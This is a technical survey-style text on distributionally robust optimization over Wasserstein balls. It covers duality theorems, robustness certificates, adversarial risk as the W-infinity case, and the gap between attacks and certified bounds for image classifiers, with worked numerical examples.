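# Robustness of learned representations under worst-case perturbations in a Wasserstein ball

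## Background: Wasserstein distance, encoders and causal models

Distributionally robust optimization is a method from statistics and operations research that evaluates a decision by its worst average result over a family of probability distributions. Before deploying a trained model, practitioners ask how bad its features can become if the data change a little, and this method makes that question precise. The features are the numbers the model computes from each raw input, and other software often relies on them without access to the input.

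Take a hospital that trains a network on scans from one machine and later buys another. Perhaps every scan now comes out slightly brighter. Perhaps nearly all scans look as they did before and a handful look very different. Accuracy on the old scans is a poor guide to either case. The hospital can instead fix a distance r, consider every distribution of scans within that distance of the old one, and look for the worst average loss among them. With P for the old distribution and Q for a candidate new one:

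worst-case risk = sup { E_Q[loss] : Q lies within distance r of P }

E_Q is the average under Q, and "sup" is the largest value that the candidate distributions reach or approach. The set of candidates is called the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) notes that the field usually credits the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The approach falls between stochastic programming, which takes one distribution as given, and robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome regardless of its probability.

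### Encoders and pushforwards

A representation, or encoder, is a function g that maps an input x to a vector g(x) in a latent space. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) allows g to be any such function. A downstream classifier h takes g(x) as input and outputs a label, so the full classifier is the composition f = h∘g. Since h receives only g(x), it cannot recover a distinction that g has erased, which is a reason to study the encoder separately, before choosing h.

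An encoder g maps each input x to a feature g(x), so it also maps a distribution of inputs P to a distribution of features. This distribution is called the pushforward of P, written g_#P, and drawing x from P and computing g(x) gives a sample from it. For example, if P puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, and g(x) = 3x, then g_#P puts half its mass on 0 and half on 3. If the two inputs shift to 0.1 and 1.1, the features shift to 0.3 and 3.3. The shift is three times as large in the latent space as in the data, though a different g could shrink it.

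### Moving one distribution onto another

Measuring how much a distribution has changed requires a distance. For the Wasserstein distance, we can picture two distributions P and Q as piles of sand, as Kuhn and colleagues do, and reshape the first into the second by moving sand from place to place. A coupling is a complete plan for moving the sand. Formally, it is a joint distribution γ over pairs (x, x′) with first marginal P and second marginal Q, and it specifies how much mass moves from each x to each x′. The ground cost is the cost of moving one unit of mass from x to x′, and the coupling with the lowest total cost determines the Wasserstein distance.

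The usual ground cost is a power of an ordinary distance d between points, such as the Euclidean distance. For an order p of at least 1:

W_p(P, Q) = ( inf over couplings γ of E_γ[ d(x, x′)^p ] )^(1/p)

Higher orders p penalize long moves more heavily, as a small example shows. Let P put half its mass on 0 and half on 1, and let Q put half on 1 and half on 2. One plan moves all the mass right by 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 2. With p = 1, the plans are equally good because both move the mass an average distance of 1. With p = 2, the first plan is better because its average squared distance is 1, while the second plan's is half of 2², which is 2.

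As p grows without limit, the longest move comes to decide everything. The limit is

W_∞(P, Q) = inf over couplings γ of the longest move that γ makes

where moves that carry no mass do not count. How much sand makes the longest trip no longer matters.

The Wasserstein ball of radius r around a distribution P is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ r. P is usually the empirical distribution, which gives equal weight to each data point in a sample.

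Two conventions complicate comparisons between papers. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) defines the Wasserstein distance without the final root, so with squared distance as the ground cost, its radius is in squared units. A W_2 ball of radius 0.1 therefore has radius 0.01 in the paper's notation. The paper also assigns infinite cost to changing a label, as most work on classifiers does, so an adversary may blur a photograph of a cat but may not relabel it as a dog.

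### What the order p permits

The choice of p is more a choice of threat than a technicality. For example, there might be 100 data points, each with weight 0.01, and a ball of radius 0.1.

In a W_∞ ball of radius 0.1, every point may move by up to 0.1. Under W_2 with the same radius, the average squared distance moved may not exceed 0.01. For 100 points, the squared distances can therefore sum to at most 1, so all the points can move 0.1, or 25 of them can move 0.2, or a single point can move 1 while the rest stay put. Under W_1, the average distance may not exceed 0.1, so the distances can sum to at most 10, and a single point can move 10 if the rest stay put.

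For finite p, the adversary can also move just a fraction of a point's mass, and can move it further than it could move the whole point. A mass m can travel a distance of up to r/m^(1/p), which grows without limit as m shrinks. Only W_∞ caps the distance that any mass can travel.

Suppose a classifier gets all 100 points right and, for each point, the nearest input it gets wrong is exactly 0.15 away. The table gives the worst error rate in each ball.

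| Distance | Constraint at radius 0.1 | Longest move for one whole point | Worst error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_∞ | every move at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| W_2 | mean squared move at most 0.01 | 1 | 44.4% |
| W_1 | mean move at most 0.1 | 10 | 66.7% |

In the W_2 row, moving each point uses 0.0225 of the total budget of 1. The adversary can therefore move 44 whole points and four ninths of another, which leaves the split point's mass in two places. The worst distribution thus has mass at 101 locations. The same thing happens in the attack on image classifiers in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025), where, for finite p, the optimal plan needs at most N + 1 locations for N data points.

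Le and colleagues' measurements on real networks follow the pattern of the table. One network correctly classified 84.59% of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. They then attacked it at radius 8/255, measuring distance as the largest change to any pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The lowest accuracy they found was 55.54% under W_∞, 25.19% under W_2 and 12.89% under W_1. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, a second network's accuracy fell from 52.92% to 25.26%, 2.65% and 0.00% respectively at radius 4/255. The attacks may not have found the worst perturbations, so the true worst-case accuracies may be lower.

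Kuhn and colleagues give a short proof that W_p never decreases as p rises, so at equal radius the W_1 ball contains the W_2 ball, which contains the W_∞ ball. Worst-case accuracy therefore cannot rise as p falls, but the proof doesn't show how much it drops. The drop can be large. At a radius of 8/255, one network was right more than half the time under one order and only one time in eight under a lower order, so a radius quoted without its order is close to meaningless.

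Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, explain why an attack bounded in W_p with finite p does more damage than one bounded in W_∞. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a small perturbation is enough to misclassify them. With finite p, the attacker has a budget shared across images and can use what is left on images further from the boundary. A W_∞ attacker has the same limit for every image and cannot transfer the unused part. They call W_∞ the pointwise threat and finite p the distributional threat, a distinction that *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) also adopts. They tested leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers hardened against pointwise attacks. At radius 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under a pointwise attack and 45.46%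 under a W_2 attack, so hardening against pointwise attacks protected the networks only partially against distributional ones.

The pointwise threat is the one studied in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. The standard measure is adversarial risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has some altered version within distance r that the classifier gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that adversarial risk equals the worst error rate over a W_∞ ball of radius r. The distributional problem therefore includes the pointwise one as the case p = ∞.

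### Why not Kullback–Leibler?

Statisticians have other ways to compare distributions, and the best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions on a list of values it is

KL(Q, P) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i)

where q_i and p_i are the probabilities that Q and P give to the i-th value. It belongs to a family called f-divergences, all of which compare the two probabilities of the same value and pay no attention to how far apart different values are.

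The KL divergence of Q from P is infinite if Q gives any probability to a value that P never produces, because the ratio q_i/p_i then has a zero denominator. A KL ball around a sample of 100 scans therefore contains only reweightings of those scans. If a new machine brightens every scan by a thousandth, the new distribution is at infinite KL divergence from the old one, but close to it in Wasserstein distance. The Pearson χ² divergence, another common choice, has the same limitation as KL.

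Some f-divergence balls can reach unseen values, and Kuhn and colleagues list examples. Total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, stays finite when mass moves to new values. So does the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Researchers often add a rule that forbids new values. Without that rule, these balls can be too permissive, because the divergence is the same whichever unseen values receive the mass. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 lets an adversary replace ten of the 100 scans with anything, from slightly brighter scans to pages of static. A swapped KL ball of the same radius lets the adversary move about 9.5% of the mass, again with no limit on where it goes.

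Some experimental evidence favours transport, though it comes from only one test on one problem. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) reports a numerical test in which the worst distribution in a swapped-KL ball broke into disconnected pieces, while the worst one in a Wasserstein ball looked more plausible. f-divergences are a natural choice when the proportions of existing groups change. If the share of elderly patients doubles from 10% to 20% while the scans within each age group stay the same, the KL divergence is only about 0.04. If the two groups' scans lie 10 units apart, however, the W_1 distance is 1, ten times the radius in the example above. Sinha and colleagues explain that f-divergences work well when the support, the set of values a distribution can produce, is fixed, whereas a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with a different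 support, which matters for new sensor noise.

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so we cannot find the worst one by checking them all. Duality makes the search manageable by replacing it with a separate search around each data point that penalizes distance from that point.

### Two meanings of "Wasserstein adversarial"

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) studies a different problem with a similar name. It treats each image as a distribution of mass, rescaled so that the pixel intensities add up to 1, and measures the distance between two images by how much intensity must move between pixels and how far. A radius of 0.1 means moving 10% of the image's mass by one pixel. Attacks within that radius cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%, and training on such attacks raised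 accuracy under attack to 76%.

This distance matches human perception of some changes that pixel-by-pixel measures badly misjudge. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with an image six pixels wide. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right changes some pixels from black to white, but the mass moves only a short distance. Turning every pixel slightly grey changes each pixel little, but a lot of mass has to cross half the image. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) measures common changes such as translation and finds that the pixel-mass distance grows roughly in line with the size of the change, while the Euclidean distance does not.

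*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) supplied the first certified defence against the attack. It adds random noise to the flows of intensity between neighbouring pixels, averages the classifier's answers, and computes for each image a radius within which the averaged answer cannot change. This certificate covers one image at a time, whereas a ball of data distributions concerns the average loss over a population of images, and a radius of 0.1 in one sense cannot be converted into a radius in the other. Wong and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that they perturb each example while Sinha and colleagues perturb the data distribution. The two ideas can be combined by using pixel-mass distance as the ground cost between images.

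### Causal models and their noise

So far the ball has been centered on a distribution of inputs. Often some process generates the inputs, and it makes more sense to ask what happens if the randomness behind that process changes. Answering this requires a model of the process.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) separates the model into a deterministic part, which is the equations, and an environment, which is the joint distribution of the noise terms. The noise terms are exogenous, which means that nothing inside the model causes them.

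Two variables are enough to show how this works:

X1 = U1

X2 = 3·X1 + U2

We can read X1 as the dose of a drug and X2 as the patient's response, both as deviations from the average. U1 stands for whatever makes doctors prescribe more or less, and U2 for differences between patients. We assume U1 and U2 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = 3·U1 + U2, so the variables depend only on the noise. Felekis and colleagues call this the reduced form. In a linear model it is a matrix M applied to the noise, and here M has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). The distribution of the variables is the pushforward of the environment through M, just as the distribution of features is the pushforward of the data through an encoder. The response has variance 9 + 1 = 10, of which 9 comes from the dose.

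An intervention sets a variable's value and removes its dependence on its causes. If a trial protocol fixes the dose at 2, written do(X1 = 2), then X1 = 2 replaces the first equation and the response becomes X2 = 6 + U2, with mean 6 and variance 1. Setting a variable differs from observing it. A doctor who observes a response of 5 should infer a high dose, averaging 1.5 if the noise is Gaussian. If someone instead sets the response to 5 by other means, do(X2 = 5), the mean dose stays at 0 because the arrow runs from dose to response.

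A change of environment, by contrast, leaves the equations intact and changes only the distribution of U1 and U2, as might happen in a hospital where doctors prescribe more freely. Felekis and colleagues place a Wasserstein ball around the environment and consider the worst case within it to test whether a coarse causal model still agrees with a detailed one when the noise changes. They assume that the noise terms within a model are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. But an unrestricted ball around such an environment also contains distributions in which U1 and U2 rise and fall together.

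Shifts of the same size in the noise can move the variables by different amounts, so a radius on the noise differs from a radius on the variables. Raising U1 by 0.1 in every patient raises the dose by 0.1 and the response by 0.3, a combined move of about 0.32. Raising U2 by 0.1 moves the variables by only 0.1. Under do(X1 = 2), the shift in U1 has no effect because the dose no longer depends on U1, while the shift in U2 still raises the response by 0.1.

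## The worst-case expected loss and its dual form

A model has adjustable parameters θ, which here cover both the encoder and the classifier on top of it. Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss on a data point z, where z is an input together with its label. Training for the worst case in a Wasserstein ball around P means solving

min over θ of sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : W_p(Q, P) ≤ r }

The formula describes a game in which the designer first fixes θ. An adversary then looks at θ and moves probability mass, within the budget r, to make the expected loss as large as possible. "Adversary" is only a name for the supremum, so the formula can be useful even when nobody is attacking the model.

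This order of moves matches deployment, where the data change after the model is released. If the adversary had to commit first, the designer could tailor θ to the known Q, so the value of the game would be the same or lower. The two orders can give different answers for neural networks, and *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) analyses them separately.

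With θ fixed, only the supremum remains, and this is the worst-case risk that a certificate has to bound. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* that computing it directly usually fails, because the expected loss can be hard to evaluate exactly under even one distribution in the ball.

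### From distributions to single points

The way around this is to charge the adversary for moving mass instead of rationing it. Let c(z, z0) = d(z, z0)^p be the ground cost and ρ = r^p the budget in the same units. From here on, π stands for a coupling and γ ≥ 0 for the price per unit of cost. The robust surrogate at a data point z0 is

φ_γ(θ; z0) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0) }

The surrogate loss at z0 is the highest value, over all points z, of the loss at z minus a penalty for moving from z0 to z. The penalty is scaled by γ and is zero when z = z0, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss at z0. A large γ keeps the surrogate close to the ordinary loss, and at γ = 0 it equals the highest loss at any point.

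Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved the duality theorem on which most later work relies:

sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : W_p(Q, P) ≤ r } = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(θ; z0)] }

The left side is a search over all distributions in the ball, while the right side is a search over one number, γ, with a separate search from each data point. A sample of 100 scans therefore requires 100 searches for each value of γ.

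Half of the theorem takes one line. Take any Q in the ball, any γ, and a coupling π of P and Q whose mean cost is at most ρ. Then

E_Q[ℓ(z)] ≤ E_π[ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z0)] + γρ ≤ E_P[φ_γ(z0)] + γρ

The first inequality holds because the added term, γ times the unused budget, cannot be negative. The second holds because replacing each destination with the best one from the same starting point cannot lower the value. These two inequalities are enough for a certificate, since every γ gives a valid upper bound. A poor choice of γ only makes the bound loose.

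The other half, that the best γ leaves no gap, is harder to prove. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short argument that treats the worst-case risk as a function of the budget ρ. This function never falls as ρ grows, and it is concave. To see the concavity, suppose the adversary can reach Q1 with budget ρ1 and Q2 with budget ρ2. An equal mixture of Q1 and Q2 needs at most the average of the two budgets, and its expected loss is the average of the two losses, so the worst-case risk at the average budget is at least that high.

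A concave curve is the lower envelope of its tangent lines. The line with slope γ meets the vertical axis at the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] minus γ times the transport cost, over all distributions Q with no limit on the budget. Without a shared budget, each z0 can move independently to the point that maximizes the loss minus γ times the cost of moving there, so the intercept is the mean of the surrogate. This replaces a search over distributions with a search over points. Zhang and colleagues prove that the dual formula holds exactly when the supremum and average can be exchanged in this way, and they verify this condition for the standard Wasserstein setting.

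Blanchet and Murthy assume only that the loss has a finite mean under P and is upper semicontinuous, which means that it may jump but must take the higher value at the jump. They assume even less about the points, which in their applications are whole random paths of an insurer's reserves. The same formula therefore applies to Wasserstein balls of distributions over images, feature vectors or the noise of a causal model.

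The optimal γ is also the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the budget. If it is positive, a worst-case distribution uses the whole budget. If it is zero, the budget is already large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest.

Blanchet and Murthy point out that the worst-case risk is infinite when the loss grows faster than the transport cost. In that case, no γ makes the dual objective finite. For example, with a squared loss on the whole real line and a W_1 ball of radius r, the adversary can move a small mass m a distance r/m. This adds about r²/m to the mean of z², which grows without bound as m shrinks. Squared losses on unbounded data therefore need p ≥ 2.

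The theorem also reproduces the error rates in the earlier table. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let c be the minimum transport cost of moving a correctly classified point to an error. The point's surrogate is then max(0, 1 − γc). In the table, all 100 points lay 0.15 from an error, so under W_2 at radius 0.1 we have c = 0.15² = 0.0225 and ρ = 0.1² = 0.01. The dual minimizes 0.01γ + max(0, 1 − 0.0225γ) over γ. Its minimum, at γ = 1/0.0225 ≈ 44.4, is 0.444, which matches the 44.4% found by counting moves. Blanchet and Murthy show that 1/γ acts as a cutoff in general. A worst distribution moves the points with c below 1/γ, leaves those with c above it in place, and moves only part of the mass exactly at the cutoff.

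### One example worked both ways

Let z be a single number with loss (2z)², and suppose 2z has root-mean-square 1 under P, so the expected loss under P is 1. The adversary can replace P with any distribution within W_2 distance 0.1 of it.

In the direct argument, a point that moves from z0 to z has 2z = 2z0 + 2(z − z0). The root-mean-square of a sum is at most the sum of the root-mean-squares, so 2z has root-mean-square at most 1 + 2·0.1 = 1.2, and the expected loss is at most 1.2² = 1.44. The adversary reaches this value by stretching every point to z = 1.2·z0. Each point then moves by 0.2·z0, and since z0 has root-mean-square 0.5, the moves have root-mean-square 0.1, which equals the radius.

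The dual argument starts from the surrogate with ρ = 0.1² = 0.01:

φ_γ(z0) = sup over z of { 4z² − γ(z − z0)² }

For γ of 4 or less, the loss outgrows the charge and the mean surrogate is infinite. For γ above 4, setting the derivative to zero gives z = γz0/(γ − 4), and substituting this back gives φ_γ(z0) = 4γz0²/(γ − 4). The mean of z0² is 1/4, so the mean surrogate is γ/(γ − 4), and the dual problem is to minimize

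0.01γ + γ/(γ − 4)

The derivative is 0.01 − 4/(γ − 4)², which is zero at γ = 24. The value there is 0.24 + 1.2 = 1.44, and the maximizing z is 24·z0/20 = 1.2·z0, the same stretch as before.

| γ | Charge 0.01γ | Mean surrogate | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 44 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| 104 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.08 |

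Every row gives a valid upper bound, but only the one at γ = 24 is exact. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for the variance of a weighted sum of variables. The largest variance in a W_2 ball of radius r is (σ + r‖w‖)², where σ is the standard deviation of the sum under the distribution at the ball's center and w is the weight vector. With σ = 1, ‖w‖ = 2 and r = 0.1, this is again 1.44.

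A popular shortcut replaces the supremum with an estimate based on the gradient of the loss at the data. For W_2, it estimates the worst-case risk as the ordinary risk plus r times the root-mean-square gradient. Kwon and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind become accurate as the radius shrinks, for smooth losses on bounded data, and they use one as a training objective. In the example, the gradient is 8z with root-mean-square 4, so the estimate is 1 + 0.4 = 1.40, which is below the true value of 1.44. Chu (2026) argues in *Concave Certificates* that because a gradient estimate is not an upper bound, it can guide training but cannot certify robustness.

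### Training against the surrogate

Sinha and colleagues use the surrogate to train networks. They give up on a prescribed radius, fix γ instead, and minimize the mean surrogate over θ. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a training example z0.
2. Starting at z0, climb the function ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z0) by gradient ascent to an approximate maximum ẑ.
3. Change θ by one gradient step that lowers the loss at ẑ.

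The last step works because, when the maximizer is unique, the gradient of the surrogate with respect to θ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that maximizer. In the experiments, gradient ascent takes 15 steps, and training takes five to ten times as long as usual.

Gradient ascent reaches the true maximum if the function has a single peak, which a large enough γ guarantees. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to z changes by at most K, the smoothness constant, per unit of distance, and the cost is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as half the squared distance. If γ > K, the charge bends the function down faster than the loss can bend it up. The loss minus the charge is then strongly concave, so it has one peak, and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. The full squared distance curves twice as fast as the condition requires,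 so γ > K/2 is enough for that cost. In the worked example K is 8, so K/2 matches the threshold of 4.

Under these conditions, Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the training objective falls in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, the usual rate for non-convex problems, down to a floor set by the error in the inner maximization. The guarantee covers only strong penalties, which correspond to small radii. It also does not cover a transport cost equal to the square of the largest change to any pixel, because that cost does not add curvature in every direction. In that case they use a heuristic.

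Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). The gradient of this function jumps at zero, so no finite K exists. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation within a box around the input is NP-hard for ReLU networks, using an earlier reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT. The problem is therefore hard for some ReLU networks, but it may still be easy for a particular trained network. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth substitutes such as exponential linear units, which bend gradually at zero.

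Smooth units alone do not establish strong concavity at a given γ, because K may be large or unknown. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues found strong concavity for 98% of the training images, but when they halved γ, the condition failed for more than 10%. When the condition fails, the climb can stop at a lower peak. The computed surrogate is then too low, and the number used for certification may no longer be an upper bound.

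Training of this kind can help with changes that the adversary was not programmed to make. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while an adversary perturbed the state that followed each action. When they doubled the pole's weight after training, the robust agent kept it up for an average of 334 out of 400 possible steps, compared with 150 for an ordinary agent. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 398.5 and 189.8. The comparison is encouraging but narrow, because it covers one simple task and includes no other robust method.

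Later work tries to handle weak penalties, where the inner function has many peaks. Cheng and colleagues treat the adversary as a map that sends each point to its new position, and they alternate between updating the map and θ instead of solving the inner maximization fully at every step. They prove convergence for both weak and strong penalties, and they train a second network to imitate the map so that it also applies to new points. With a weak penalty, however, the method may settle on a point that is only locally the worst, so it can supply bad cases for stress tests but not the certificate.

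Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, smooth the supremum instead. They draw random points from a Gaussian around each data point and replace the supremum with

τ · log of the mean of exp( (ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z0)) / τ )

where a small τ gives most of the weight to the worst points drawn. The result has usable gradients even where the supremum has a kink. But an average of this kind can never exceed the true maximum, so it bounds the surrogate from below, which is the wrong side for a certificate. Sampling also becomes expensive in high dimensions. In one of their problems, on a network with 350 edges, ten draws for each of 100 training samples would mean about 122 million random numbers per step, so they work with small batches.

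### A certificate for the whole population

So far P could be the empirical distribution of a sample. A hospital cares about the population from which its scans came, and the centre of the relevant ball is then an unknown distribution P0. Sinha and colleagues extend the dual bound to this case. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of n training examples, for every θ and every budget ρ at once,

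sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : Q within budget ρ of P0 } ≤ γρ + (mean surrogate on the sample) + ε_n(t)

The guarantee has to cover every θ at once because training chooses θ by looking at the same sample. The statistical term ε_n(t) pays for this:

ε_n(t) = b1·γ·√(M/n)·∫₀¹ √(log N(Mu)) du + b2·M·√(t/n)

M is a bound on the absolute value of the loss, and b1 and b2 are numerical constants. The covering number N(Mu) is the smallest number of loss functions needed for every loss function the model can produce to be within Mu of at least one of them. The integral therefore measures how flexible the model is. The last term sets the confidence level, and t = 3 gives about 95%. Both terms shrink like 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as much data. For a model with d parameters whose loss varies smoothly with them, the first term scales as √(d/n).

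The first two terms depend on the data and are easy to compute when the climb succeeds. They are tightest when the budget ρ equals the mean transport cost of moving the data points to the surrogate's maximizers. Sinha and colleagues call this cost the achieved level of robustness. In the worked example, the mean cost at γ = 24 is 0.01, and the bound is exact at ρ = 0.01. At radius 0.2, where ρ = 0.04, the bound with the same γ is 0.96 + 1.2 = 2.16, while the true worst case is 1.4² = 1.96.

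The statistical term is the weak part of the bound. Sinha and colleagues concede that covering numbers can become prohibitively large for deep networks and that the full bound may be too loose for security-critical use. As a fallback that avoids this term, they suggest applying the dual bound directly to a test set. The bound then holds with certainty if the surrogate is correct, but it covers distributions near those test examples, not near the population.

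### The Lipschitz bound

A simpler certificate needs no search at all. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. For such a loss,

worst-case risk over a W_1 ball of radius r ≤ ordinary risk + L·r

To prove it, take any Q in the ball and any coupling π of P and Q. Then

E_Q[ℓ(z)] − E_P[ℓ(z0)] = E_π[ℓ(z) − ℓ(z0)] ≤ L·E_π[d(z, z0)]

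The left side does not depend on the coupling, so we can choose couplings whose mean distance is arbitrarily close to W_1(P, Q), which is at most r. The duality theorem gives the same bound. At γ = L, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move, so the surrogate equals the ordinary loss and the dual bound is L·r plus the ordinary risk. The bound holds for all p because a W_1 ball contains every W_p ball of the same radius.

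Chu notes that the bound is exact for linear models but often conservative otherwise, because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere, even where the adversary cannot exploit it within the allowed radius. For example, the loss (2z)² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, so we restrict z to the interval from −1 to 1, where the slope reaches 8. Suppose half the data is at −0.5 and half at 0.5. At radius 0.1, the Lipschitz bound is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The worst W_1 adversary moves a fifth of the mass outward by 0.5, to the ends of the interval. This raises the loss on that mass by 3, so the worst-case risk is 1.6. Under W_2 the worst case is still 1.44.

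Chu's own certificate closes the gap in this example. It uses the largest rise in loss within distance t of any data point, plotted against t. The height at the radius of the lowest concave curve above this plot bounds the increase in expected loss. Here the loss rises by at most 3, at distance 0.5, and the concave curve up to that distance is a straight line with slope 6. The bound at radius 0.1 is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, which is exact. For W_2, the same construction with t² on the horizontal axis gives 1.44. The certificate does not need a Lipschitz loss, but the largest rise is hard to compute for a deep network, so practical methods use substitutes that may be looser.

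Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the class boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The Lipschitz bound can still bound it indirectly when applied to a continuous loss that is never below the error.

### Adversarial risk as the W_∞ case

Dual bounds with finite p price a shared budget. Under W_∞ there is nothing to share, and the worst case separates into single points without any γ:

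sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : W_∞(Q, P) ≤ r } = E_P[ sup { ℓ(θ; z) : d(z, z0) ≤ r } ]

When the loss simply counts errors, the right side is adversarial risk, and the formula becomes the equality that Zhu and colleagues proved.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that W_∞(Q, P) ≤ r holds exactly when some coupling of P and Q moves no mass further than r. Under that coupling, the loss at each destination is at most the highest loss within r of the starting point, so averaging shows that the left side is at most the right. For the reverse inequality, we send each z0 to the worst point within r of it, or to one nearly as bad. The resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its expected loss is as close to the right side as we like.

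The second direction requires the rule that picks the worst points to be regular enough for its average to exist. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which includes the error rate. Zhang and colleagues prove it for any measurable loss with a continuous distance on a complete, separable space, such as Euclidean distance between images. They also construct an unusual space where the equality fails: all distinct points lie between 100 and 102 apart, and the left side is 1 while the right side is 0. Pydi and Jog found that neglecting such conditions had led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers, though it may do no harm in applied work.

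Since a W_2 ball contains the W_∞ ball of the same radius, any upper bound on the worst-case expected loss over the W_2 ball also bounds adversarial risk. A certificate from the surrogate therefore holds against attacks that move every input by up to r, where r = √ρ when the cost is squared distance. A bound on adversarial risk does not necessarily bound the worst-case loss over the W_2 ball, as the classifier in the earlier table showed.

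Even the best possible classifier can have positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog show that, under this definition, zero risk requires the inputs of different classes to lie at least 2r apart. If a healthy scan and a diseased one are less than 2r apart, the adversary can move both to the same point between them, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both.

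## How tight the certificates for deep networks are

A certificate puts a ceiling on the worst-case risk, and an attack puts a floor under it. An attack constructs one particular distribution inside the ball, and the loss under any one member of the ball cannot exceed the supremum over all of them. So

loss under the attack ≤ worst-case risk ≤ certificate

The gap between the loss an attack achieves and the certified upper bound limits how loose the certificate can be. Suppose an attack raises a classifier's error rate to 40% and a certificate caps it at 65%. The worst-case error rate is between the two, so each is off by at most 25 percentage points, but the gap doesn't show whether the attack is weak or the certificate is loose. If the two numbers agree, both equal the worst case. A certificate is vacuous when its bound is at least the largest value the loss can take, such as an error rate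 of 100%.

Failing to find an attack does not lower the upper bound on a model's worst-case loss. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) objects to the common argument that a model must be robust because nobody has found an adversarial example. A heuristic search covers only some of the allowed perturbations, and a robust model must withstand all of them.

### How much the attacks miss

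Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed both a certificate and an attack. Their revision of October 2026, retitled *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, no longer has the certificate among its contributions, and its attack works in two stages. The first stage looks for errors close to each correctly classified image:

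1. Pick the wrong labels with the highest scores (three of them on CIFAR-10).
2. For each one, move the image in steps of a quarter of the radius, in the direction that most raises the wrong label's score relative to the right one's. Stop at the first misclassified image, or after 16 steps.
3. Repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct image and the first misclassified one, and keep the closest error found.

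The second stage decides how much of each image's mass to send to the errors. With the destinations fixed, this is a linear program. If the goal is to maximize the error rate and each image has one candidate error, the solution is to move mass from the images closest to their errors first, until the budget runs out.

The halving step matters because the perturbations share one budget. Under W_2, an error found at twice the necessary distance uses four times as much of that budget, so the adversary can cause only a quarter as many errors. When Le and colleagues added halving to four older attacks, average accuracy fell by a further 3 to 20 points under W_1 and W_2.

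One of those older attacks, by Bai and colleagues, moves each image's whole mass to a single new place. Under W_2 at radius 8/255, it left a CIFAR-10 network with 46.71% accuracy. Using the same attack to propose destinations, but adding halving and choosing the masses by linear program, lowered accuracy to 31.42%, and the new search lowered it to the 25.19% mentioned earlier. The lower bound on the same network's worst-case error therefore rose from 53% to 75%. Over ten CIFAR-10 networks, average accuracy was 45.6% under the older attack and 29.5% under the new one. When a certificate is compared with the older attack, part of the gap between them is therefore due to the weakness of the attack rather than the looseness of the certificate.

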